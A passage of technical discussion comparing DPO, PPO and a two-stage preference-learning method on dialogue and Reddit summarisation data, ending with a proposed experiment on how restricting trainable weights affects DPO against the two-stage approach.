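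The experiments by Xu and colleagues are consistent with this. Their proposed method combines a preference model with the reference policy so that an error in one does little harm if the other is right. On the Anthropic dialogue data, a version with a Bradley–Terry reward model won 57 per cent of comparisons against PPO and performed about as well as DPO. They interpret PPO's weak result as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model fits those judgements poorly. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the reference model had seen only a filtered part of the data, the new method clearly beat both PPO and DPO.

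Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of a restricted policy. Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable weights but did not train a two-stage model. Xu and colleagues trained both DPO and two-stage models, without varying the number of weights. A direct test would train policies by both methods, keeping the comparisons and the reward model fixed, and measure whether DPO falls further behind the two-stage method as the number of trainable weights shrinks.
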